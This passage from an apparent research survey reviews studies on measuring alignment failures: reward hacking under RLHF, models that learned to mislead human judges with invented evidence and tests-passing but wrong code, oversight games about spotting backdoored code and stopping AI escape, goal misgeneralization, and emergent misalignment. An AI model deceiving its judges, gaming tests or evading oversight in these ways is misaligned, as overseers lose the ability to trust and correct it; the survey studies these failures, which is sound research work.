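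The policy and the reward model were both updated after every 64 choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that the method would need only a million choices to match ordinary training on a billion. This projection extends two fitted curves far beyond the data, since their ordinary training runs used at most 200,000 choices. The same simulator supplied the choices and judged the results, so some of the improvement may be specific to that simulator.

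Removing bad comparisons can also help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a small, carefully checked set did not improve the reward model. When people checked some of the comparisons and language models used those as examples for checking the rest, scores kept rising as the data grew. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 comparisons, or 1.8% of an early 16-million-comparison version of the dataset, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

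In a smaller trial, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. These scores measure how often a reward model picks the right answer on benchmarks, not how good a policy trained on it would be. Liu and colleagues found that improvements on RewardBench, the standard benchmark, often did not carry over to other tests.

More data can even make the policy worse. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that adding 5 million new prompts to an original 1 million at ByteDance did not improve performance. For about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model scored the policy's answers above reference answers that were supposed to be as good as possible. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse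 than the references and exploited flaws in the reward model.

They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, where there was less reward hacking, and performance rose. When they kept 20% or 50%, performance fell again. The extra data were prompts for training the policy, not human comparisons for training the reward model, so the result doesn't contradict the 2026 law. But it does show that performance can fall when the policy gets more opportunities to exploit a reward model that has not improved.

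The value of more feedback also depends on what people are judging, so a single law for all human feedback would average over different trends. *WorldPM* (2025) reports on reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained on about 15 million preferences from public forums. The models got steadily better at spotting deceptive features in answers as data and model size grew. On questions with well-defined answers, only the larger models improved, and on matters of taste there was no trend.

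### How the design does on the four checks

Gold-model experiments do well on relevance because they measure over-optimization, which is a form of reward hacking. Best-of-n sampling also makes it easy to rule out a lack of skill. The same unchanged model wrote all the answers, so if the proxy picks a bad one when a better one was available, the error is in the selection.

The experiments are even better for forecasting, because they produce equations. Gao and colleagues tested one of their equations well outside the range they had used to choose it. Researchers can also repeat an experiment with a different number of comparisons, amount of noise or proxy size while keeping the "true" preferences exactly the same, which would be impossible with people.

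The main weakness in soundness is that the gold model is a language model standing in for a person. The proxies are also language models trained in similar ways, so they may share its mistakes, and a policy that exploited a shared mistake would appear to be improving. The design also leaves out the errors human judges make about what they want. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and policy training among the next things to test.

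The 2026 experiment covered varied subjects, including coding, mathematics and creative writing, but used only the first message of English conversations. More importantly, neither it nor the 2022 experiments varied the difficulty of the task. They measured the gain from more feedback on a fixed mixture of tasks, whereas Steinhardt wanted to know how much more feedback a harder task needs.

### Experiments that vary the difficulty

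*Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026) ranks robot tasks by complexity and measures how often reward models agree with people about which of two attempts was better. As the tasks became more complex, the agreement rate for three of the models approached 50%, the rate for random guessing. This is what one would expect if harder tasks need more feedback, but the study did not vary the amount of feedback, so it can't show how much more would have been enough.

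*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has the opposite limitation. It varies the number of preferences from 50 to 2,000 on three robot tasks but doesn't arrange the tasks by difficulty. Even with 2,000 preferences, a standard method succeeded less than half the time on each task. On a button-pressing task, the paper's own method did better with 100 preferences than the standard method did with 2,000. The amount of feedback a task needs therefore depends partly on the training method, so comparisons between tasks have to use the same method.

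Published feedback budgets are a poor substitute for such a comparison. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 100 preferences for a walking task and 1,000 for opening a door, but the experimenters chose those numbers in advance, so they aren't evidence that opening a door requires ten times as much feedback.

Collecting feedback only on easy tasks may not prepare a model for harder ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that training language models on easier questions did not consistently improve their performance on harder ones, or vice versa. The study did not test reward models, which might generalize differently. But *ToolRM* (2025), which trained reward models to judge how AI systems use software tools, also found that difficulty matters. Performance was best with 30,000 examples and lower with 40,000. The selection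 method took the most complex tasks first, so the average complexity fell as the dataset grew.

The 2026 theory suggests how difficulty might enter the law. Its limit on what data can achieve depends on M only through pM, the number of comparisons relevant to a given prompt. If only a tenth as many of the comparisons are relevant to a harder task, a developer needs ten times as many in total to keep the same limit. A researcher could test the effect of difficulty without accepting the theory, by taking tasks with one, two, four and eight steps and finding how many comparisons each needs for the gold score to reach a fixed target. If they needed 1,000, 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000 comparisons, the amount of feedback would triple each time the length doubled, which is a scaling exponent of about 1.6. This would be the same kind of law as Canale's, with task length in place of model size. The hard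 part would be finding a gold model that remains reliable on the longest tasks, since the robot results suggest that reward models judge those tasks worst.

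## Example: how careful the human judges have to be

More feedback helps only if the judges get it right. Someone who has a minute to check an answer may approve a mistake that they would have caught in an hour, and training then rewards the mistake. As models become more capable, developers may need increasingly careful judges, and Steinhardt wanted to know how quickly that need grows. A slightly more careful judge might be enough to steer a much more powerful model, or extra care might help less as the model gets stronger. He suggested measuring care by the time judges have or by their pay.

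### Weak and strong judges

The most worrying case is a model whose work no human expert can check. An experiment on that case would be very hard to score, because nobody could say which of the judges' verdicts were wrong. Researchers instead use a model that can fool a weak judge but not a strong one. The weak judge represents future experts who can't check a model's work, and the strong judge's verdicts are treated as correct.

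Ajeya Cotra proposed a version of this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). It is known as sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. For example, people without medical training might try to get reliable advice from a small model that knows more medicine than they do but less than doctors. The doctors' only role is to check the advice at the end. If it is nearly as good as their own, the non-experts' method may also help experts supervise a stronger model.

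Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022 with difficult exam and reading questions. People who could chat with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on the factual exam questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Many participants may have done better simply by giving their own answer when they knew it and copying the model when they didn't. This strategy beats the person or the model alone, but it involves no checking of the model's work, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

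### Approval and correctness

Suppose a judge reviews a model's answers to 100 questions before RLHF and again after it, and an expert decides which answers are right. In this invented example, the number after each arrow is the count after training:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 40 → 44 | 10 → 6 | 50 → 50 |
| Wrong answers | 20 → 32 | 30 → 18 | 50 → 50 |
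| Total | 60 → 76 | 40 → 24 | 100 → 100 |

Approval rises from 60% to 76%, so a developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would report a better model, while one who saw only the expert's would conclude that training had no effect. The gap between approval and correctness grows from 10 answers to 26 because the model has become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

The gap equals the number of wrong answers approved minus the number of right answers rejected, so the two mistakes can cancel out. A judge who approved 20 wrong answers and rejected 20 right ones would show no gap, despite misjudging 40 of 100 answers. Researchers should therefore also report the share of wrong answers that the judge approves, which rises from 40% to 64% in the example.

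### The first full experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured all of this with real people. Steinhardt was one of the authors. They used two tasks with known answers:

- In QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question.
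- In APPS, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. The 10 judges were students with programming experience, and they had ten minutes to read the program and run their own tests.

Judges earned more for correct verdicts. The models had about 7 billion parameters. For QuALITY, the researchers trained one model with a task-specific reward model and another with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. For APPS, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

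| Result, before and after RLHF | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Their effort did not fall. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. That model defended wrong answers with invented evidence and wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs. One of its programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests.

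As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers fooled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than RLHF in general.

#### A dispute about the setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code. According to their full account on ICLR Blogposts, the training program cut the QuALITY passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never received the passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

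They repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model that could read the whole passage and reason before answering. They also gave the reward model the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They still saw no reward hacking, which they defined as a rising reward with falling accuracy. This definition excludes cases where approval rises while accuracy stays the same, even though the gap between approval and correctness grows in those cases too. They tested only one of the three cases and did not repeat the study with human judges.

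The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They said cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and withholding the passage imitated people who have no time to check a long document. The second point is reasonable for a study of weak judges. But a policy that can't see the relevant part of the passage can only guess, so its wrong answers don't clearly count as an alignment failure.

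The programming result is less affected. The software cut about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if such issues explained most of the effect. This result is the better evidence of the two, although it comes from only ten judges and the rise in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

### Fitting success to the gap in ability

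Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, looked for an equation that predicts when a weaker overseer will succeed. They used language models on both sides, in four games where one model tries to get past another. From the results they gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. If the overseer's rating is E_O and its opponent's is E_M, the overseer's chance of winning is

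1 / (1 + 10^((E_M − E_O)/400)).

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models. An overseer who is 400 points behind has about a 9% chance of winning. The researchers plotted these game ratings against general ability, as rated by users' votes on Chatbot Arena, and fitted a line for each side. If the overseers' line is steeper than their opponents', oversight gets easier as both sides' general ability rises by the same amount.

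The fitted lines give these estimates for a target model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group of six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
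| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, and the researchers chose the number of checks that gave the highest overall chance of success.

Debate has by far the best result, but its 51.7% is only slightly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The slopes are more encouraging, because on three of the four sets of debate questions, stronger judges did better while stronger debaters were no more successful. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions did not get harder, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

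This is the closest anyone has come to the kind of law Steinhardt wanted, but it measures the judge's ability rather than care. Judging with a more able model is a poor substitute for giving the same person more time. The opponents were also told to deceive, whereas the models in Wen's experiment learned to mislead from an imperfect reward.

### Giving people more time

Extra time does not always make people good judges. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors reviewed programs that contained deliberately inserted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than OpenAI's critic models did, mainly, it seems, because they made fewer comments and sometimes lacked specialist knowledge. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as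 many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer bugs that did not exist.

Knowing the model's answer can also bias the person checking it. Recchia and colleagues tested this with two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told people that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right 75% of the time.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 192 people, before consulting the model | 55% |
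| The same people, after chatting with the model (about 7 minutes per question) | 71% |
| A second group, after seeing the model's answer and doing about 20 minutes of online research | 74% |
| A third group, who also got research tips from the model | 73% |
| 10 people who did online research without the model | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The second and third groups had 106 members in total, who each answered 48 questions. Even with 20 minutes of research, they did no better than someone who always accepted the model's answer. The research also made them more confident in that answer when it was wrong. They seem to have shown confirmation bias, treating evidence for any of the model's claims as support for its conclusion.

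Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but did not clearly raise overall accuracy. Paying for correct answers also made little visible difference. Partway through the study, the organisers began paying $15 for each correct answer and letting people take longer than 20 minutes, but accuracy in the group without tips stayed at 74%. This is weak evidence, because different people took part before and after the change, and few used the extra time.

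Individual differences were much larger. Two of the ten people who worked without the model scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Developers may gain more by finding good judges than by giving average ones more time.

### Adding a critic

A judge might also do better with help from a second model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), using models as judges. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic.

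They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for right solutions and one for wrong solutions, so both kinds count equally. F1 is 2PR/(P + R). For right solutions, P is the share of solutions the judge called right that were right, and R is the share of right solutions that the judge called right. P and R are defined the same way for wrong solutions. In the invented table above, macro-F1 falls from 0.70 before training to 0.59 after.

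| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4, within chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2, within chance |

In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Their critics were better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked what the critics said. In the other two pairs, the critics were no better than the judge, and the judges checked less once they had a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, the share that included independent checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%.

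Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the benefit of the critic's opening statement, so developers could use a single critique, which takes fewer resources than a full debate. But Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish when critics help. Their judges also had no human weaknesses such as fatigue.

### The slope across levels of care

A hurried crowd worker and an expert judging a superhuman model may miss mistakes for different reasons. The crowd worker could find many of them with more time, but the expert might lack the concepts needed to understand the answer, and then no amount of time would help. We therefore learn little about the expert from a study of crowd workers at one time limit.

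Researchers can partly answer this objection by testing several levels of care against several models. Suppose they found these shares of wrong answers accepted:

| Time per answer | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 60% |
| 6 minutes | 40% | 55% |
| 12 minutes | 30% | 50% |
| 24 minutes | 20% | 45% |

At three minutes, the models differ by only 10 points, but each doubling of the time removes 10 points for the weaker model and only 5 for the stronger one. Judges need 12 minutes per answer to get the share down to 30% for the weaker model and, if the trend continues, 192 minutes for the stronger one. If the slope kept flattening in stronger models, this would be an early warning of the expert's problem, while better judges could still score the results. The warning might not come, because judges could cope well with each new model until one suddenly exceeded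 their understanding. Even so, the slope is more informative than any single row of the table.

No published study seems to have measured this slope with human judges. Wen and colleagues used one time limit per task and listed not testing weaker and stronger judges as a limitation. Recchia and colleagues called for tests of whether extra time makes judges more or less accurate when they start out believing the wrong answer. Their own results at 7 and 20 minutes don't give the slope, because the two studies also differed in participants, payment and internet access.

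The easier way to run the missing experiment is to show the same answers to judges with different time limits. To answer Steinhardt's question fully, researchers would also have to train a separate model on each group's feedback, because a model that learns from careful judges may find different ways to mislead them. This would take a lot of work, since Wen's experiment took 150 hours of human labor with only one level of care.

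### Tasks that already have answers

These experiments are clearly relevant to alignment, as long as the model could have given a better answer. They are less useful for forecasting, because the study with fitted equations had no human judges and the studies with human judges didn't estimate a slope. The data are also narrow. They are mostly programs, puzzles and questions with two possible answers, and judging a research plan or a long report requires more than choosing between two answers.

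These measurements depend on known answers, which let researchers score the judges as well as the models. But developers need human judgement least on tasks with known answers, because a program can often supply the reward instead. A slope measured on programming puzzles might not hold for tasks without an answer key, where human judges matter most.

Inserting errors deliberately, as McAleese and colleagues did, partly solves this problem. Contractors added bugs to model-written answers to requests from OpenAI's training data and recorded each one, so the researchers knew of at least one error in each edited answer without needing a complete solution. Researchers could also insert a false step into a research plan and count how often judges find it in 10 minutes, an hour or a day. However, the inserted bugs were harder to spot and more severe on average than the natural errors that reviewers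 had already caught, so judges may detect planted errors at a different rate from a model's own mistakes.

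## Example: behaviour on inputs unlike the training data

Even careful judges can correct only the behaviour they see during training. People then use the model on inputs unlike its training data, a change researchers call a distribution shift. The model may lose its skill on these inputs, or it may keep its skill but pursue the wrong goal (competent misgeneralization), like the taxi driver who navigated well but took everyone to the airport.

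Suppose engineers train two delivery robots in one office building and test them in another, with these invented results:

| Outcome in the new building | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Brings the parcel to the right office | 40% | 40% |
| Gets stuck or falls | 55% | 5% |
| Brings it to wherever the office was in the old building | 5% | 55% |

Both robots have the same success rate, but better navigation would fix most of robot A's failures and almost none of robot B's. A good measurement therefore has to count the two kinds of failure separately.

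### What the image tests found

Most early tests of distribution shift used image classifiers and measured only their accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). Some conditions added artificial changes to the images, such as noise or simulated fog, while others used new, unaltered photographs.

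The models were less accurate on new photographs, but the drop was very predictable. When other researchers collected a second ImageNet test set in the same way, a model's accuracy on the original set predicted its accuracy on the new one almost perfectly (r² = 1.00). On ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, r² was 0.95. Larger models were generally more accurate on familiar pictures, so they generally did better on new ones too.

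This makes raw accuracy on new data a poor measure of robustness, because it mostly reflects general skill. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as

ρ = accuracy on the new data − β(accuracy on the familiar data),

where β is the accuracy on the new data that the trend among ordinary models predicts. They illustrated the problem with two models like those below. The trend here is invented: the shift halves the odds of a right answer.

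| | Familiar data | New data | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 67% | +8 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 82% | −6 points |

Model A's odds of being correct on familiar data are 4 to 1. Halving them gives 2 to 1, or 67% accuracy. Halving model B's odds of 9 to 1 gives 4.5 to 1, or 82%. Model B is slightly more accurate on the new data, but model A handles the shift better than we would expect from its general skill.

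Effective robustness can mislead readers who don't also look at accuracy. On one test with video frames, models trained to resist tiny deliberate distortions had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among models with one common architecture, that training lowered accuracy on the difficult frames by 8.5 points on average. The models had become less accurate on everything, but their accuracy on the difficult frames fell less than the trend predicted.

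Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts. Even then, the accurate models that benefited gained only about one or two points on new photographs, and one model trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

Steinhardt objected that this kind of evidence relied on pre-training data that resembled the test, which developers can't count on in a truly new situation. There were also early signs that larger models do worse on some distribution shifts. His other objection was that the tests scored single classifications, although the largest risks come from systems that carry out a coherent series of actions. If a classifier labels a cow as a camel, it is hard to tell whether it failed to recognise the cow or had learned to rely on the sand in the background. A series of actions gives more evidence of what a system is pursuing.

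### The coin at the end of the level

Steinhardt cited an early version of an experiment that uses this. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, its only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour. The researchers then moved the coin to random places.

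The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues separately counted failures of skill (dying or getting stuck) on the training levels and failures of goal (reaching the end without the coin) on the levels with moved coins.

They also needed a baseline, since an agent that ignores coins will run into some by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Without the script's result for comparison, the agent's score would look like partial success. Its small advantage may come entirely from being better at staying alive.

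A single test can't show which wrong goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of just going right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the training didn't specify which.

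The paper also gives a formal definition. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward on the new inputs is low and

p_agent(path) > p_device(path).

Here p_agent is the probability of the observed path if the policy is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals, and p_device is its probability if the policy is following a fixed rule without a goal. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed. It gave 7% for a policy that got lost when its starting point moved. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments, so for language models the definition is more useful as a conceptual guide than as something to calculate.

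The failure rate also responds to a known change in training, as a sound measurement should. The agent missed the coin much less often when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere. This helps developers who know which two goals their training fails to separate, but those goals are harder to list for a general assistant than for a game with one coin.

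### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests in which the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The best replication is *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, 7.5% of its answers to the original eight questions counted as misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a control trained on secure code. The model's refusal rate for harmful requests hardly changed (98.1% against 99.0%), so a developer who tested only refusals would have missed the problem.

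The original researchers had picked those eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate of misaligned answers was 6% instead of 20%. Other training data produce higher rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 questions from outside the training domain, with eight answers to each, and found rates of 26.8% for models trained on medical data, 34.5% for financial data and 27.3% for sports data.

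Emergent misalignment differs from the CoinRun failure in that the fine-tuned models learned from bad examples, whereas the CoinRun agent received correct rewards that were consistent with two goals. Training on insecure code explains why the models write insecure code, but not why it affects their advice about money or marriage.

#### OpenAI's internal warning sign

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for an answer in GPT-4o's internals. They had a model write bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and good advice on the same questions as a control. On 44 test prompts, models trained on bad advice from any of the fields showed broad misalignment, and models trained on the good advice did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

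They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, to compare the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature that stood out responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less so. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed as a result.

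The feature could also work as an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when bad examples made up 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models among those the researchers examined. But they found it by starting from a known failure, and they acknowledge that an unknown one would be harder to catch.

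In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that a single internal direction explains every case. They extracted a "misalignment direction" from several fine-tuned versions of the open model Olmo. The directions from the models trained on medical and financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from the models trained on medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model increased its misalignment. This doesn't refute OpenAI's earlier result, because the models and methods differ, but it suggests testing a warning sign on new kinds of training data before relying on it.

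### How much of the effect is real

In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored one set of answers with different judges and thresholds and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which are odd but harmless. A rate of 5% after training on insecure code would therefore mean little without a matched control.

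Claims about curing the problem are just as easy to get wrong. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment of one model to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw a similar recovery in a 14-billion-parameter model after 40 examples of good financial advice, and more bad advice no longer seemed to misalign it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could be misaligned again. Their study covers one model, but anyone who repeats the cure should match the lengths too.

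#### Scoring skill and behaviour separately

The most careful measurement so far is EMERGE, a benchmark that Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues present in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, on 3,202 test items. They excluded any item from the same domain as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls barely changed.

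If a behaviour's rate goes from r before fine-tuning to r′ after it, its score is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

which is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that fine-tuning used up. A rise from 60% to 77%, for example, gives (0.77 − 0.60)/0.40, or about 0.43. Readers need the original rate as well, because a rise from 0% to 43% would give about the same score. This matters most for deception, whose rates were already between 46% and 70% before any fine-tuning.

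EMERGE also tests science knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, so it can show whether a model has lost skill. The most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, averaged 0.565 but also lost 6.7 points on the skill tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Llama-3.3-70B is a clearer case of competent misgeneralization because it scored 0.306 and lost only 1.7 points.

A single misalignment rate leaves out much of this. Domingues and colleagues also put the original eight questions to all 104 fine-tuned models. Among pairs of models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. The eight questions were useful for estimating how much a model had changed, but not for identifying the ways in which it had changed.

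#### Model size

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible to misalignment. Across 13 models, the correlation with size was 0.67 for the effect of insecure code and 0.90 for the effect of reckless medical advice. However, only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. They warn that the largest models may account for the whole correlation.

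Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size. Gemma-3 scored 0.217 with 4 billion parameters and 0.220 with 12 billion, and Qwen3 scored 0.236 with 8 billion and 0.197 with 32 billion. The two studies are compatible because EMERGE included no model with more than 70 billion parameters. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether the next generation of models will be more vulnerable.

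The two newest models in EMERGE had the lowest scores, which is encouraging but not conclusive. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method could not reach much of its unusual architecture. A different method might have changed it more.

### What "unfamiliar" means for a model that has read almost everything

"Hey I feel bored", one of the standard test questions for emergent misalignment, is unlike the fine-tuning data but resembles text in the pre-training data. These experiments therefore meet only part of Steinhardt's request, which was for realistic shifts away from the pre-training data as well.

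Researchers can at least measure how far a prompt is from the fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues ran the original model on the training prompts, recorded its internal activity and averaged it to find a centre. A test prompt's distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activity it produces and that centre, so prompts that the model represents similarly are close together. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between this distance and how "evil" the fine-tuned model's answers were averaged −0.73, meaning that answers tended to be less misaligned the further the prompt was from the training data. Single prompts are probably harder to predict than this suggests, because the researchers used the layer with the strongest correlation and averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*,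 also found that activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

A test that uses only prompts unlike the training data can miss the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which is closer to what might happen by accident at a real developer. On the usual questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they asked for the answers in a code template, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations afterwards removed the misalignment on the usual questions, but not when the prompt contained hints of code. A sound test should therefore include prompts that are near to, moderately far from and distant from the training data, and report each group separately.

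It is harder to write inputs unlike the pre-training data. Domingues and colleagues could not rule out contamination in their own test. New items, such as tasks about recent events or an invented company, would avoid contamination, but their elements would still be similar to the pre-training data. A made-up scenario in which an AI system gets the chance to deceive its owners resembles much published fiction, and OpenAI's toxic persona feature suggests that models draw on such characters.

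The alternative is to control pre-training and leave out whatever the test requires to be new to the model. This is expensive, and the omission may not prevent the failure. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Tice and colleagues with four versions of the pre-training data. Narrow fine-tuning produced emergent misalignment with all four, including the version that had produced the best-behaved model before fine-tuning.

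### How the best designs do on the four checks

CoinRun and EMERGE are clearly relevant to alignment because they separate a wrong goal or harmful behaviour from a loss of skill. They are much less useful for forecasting. Langosco and colleagues did not study how the failure changes with the agent's size, and the evidence on how size affects such failures in language models is unsettled. Distance from the training data predicts which prompts will cause failures in an existing model, but not how a larger model will behave.

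EMERGE has more varied data than CoinRun, but Domingues and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations for future work, so Steinhardt's complaint about single responses still applies. CoinRun tests a coherent series of actions, but only in a toy world.

On soundness, EMERGE has good controls and two judges from different developers, but only one person checked the judges' work. It also excludes incoherent answers. Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points, so that model's scores may be based on an unrepresentative set of answers. The most serious weakness is that each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, and results can vary between runs. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, three open models became misaligned in one run but not in the other.

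A version of CoinRun for language-model agents would fill the largest gap. Researchers could train an agent to repair software on tasks where a repair passes the tests exactly when it fixes the reported fault. They could then give it tasks where the tests miss the fault, and count how often it fixes the fault, how often it passes the tests without fixing the fault, and how often it breaks the program. An agent that never sees the fault report would provide the baseline, like the script that only moves right. Researchers could repeat the experiment with several model sizes, and several training runs at each size, to see whether more capable models more often pass the tests without fixing the fault.

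## Example: wrong outputs from a model capable of better ones

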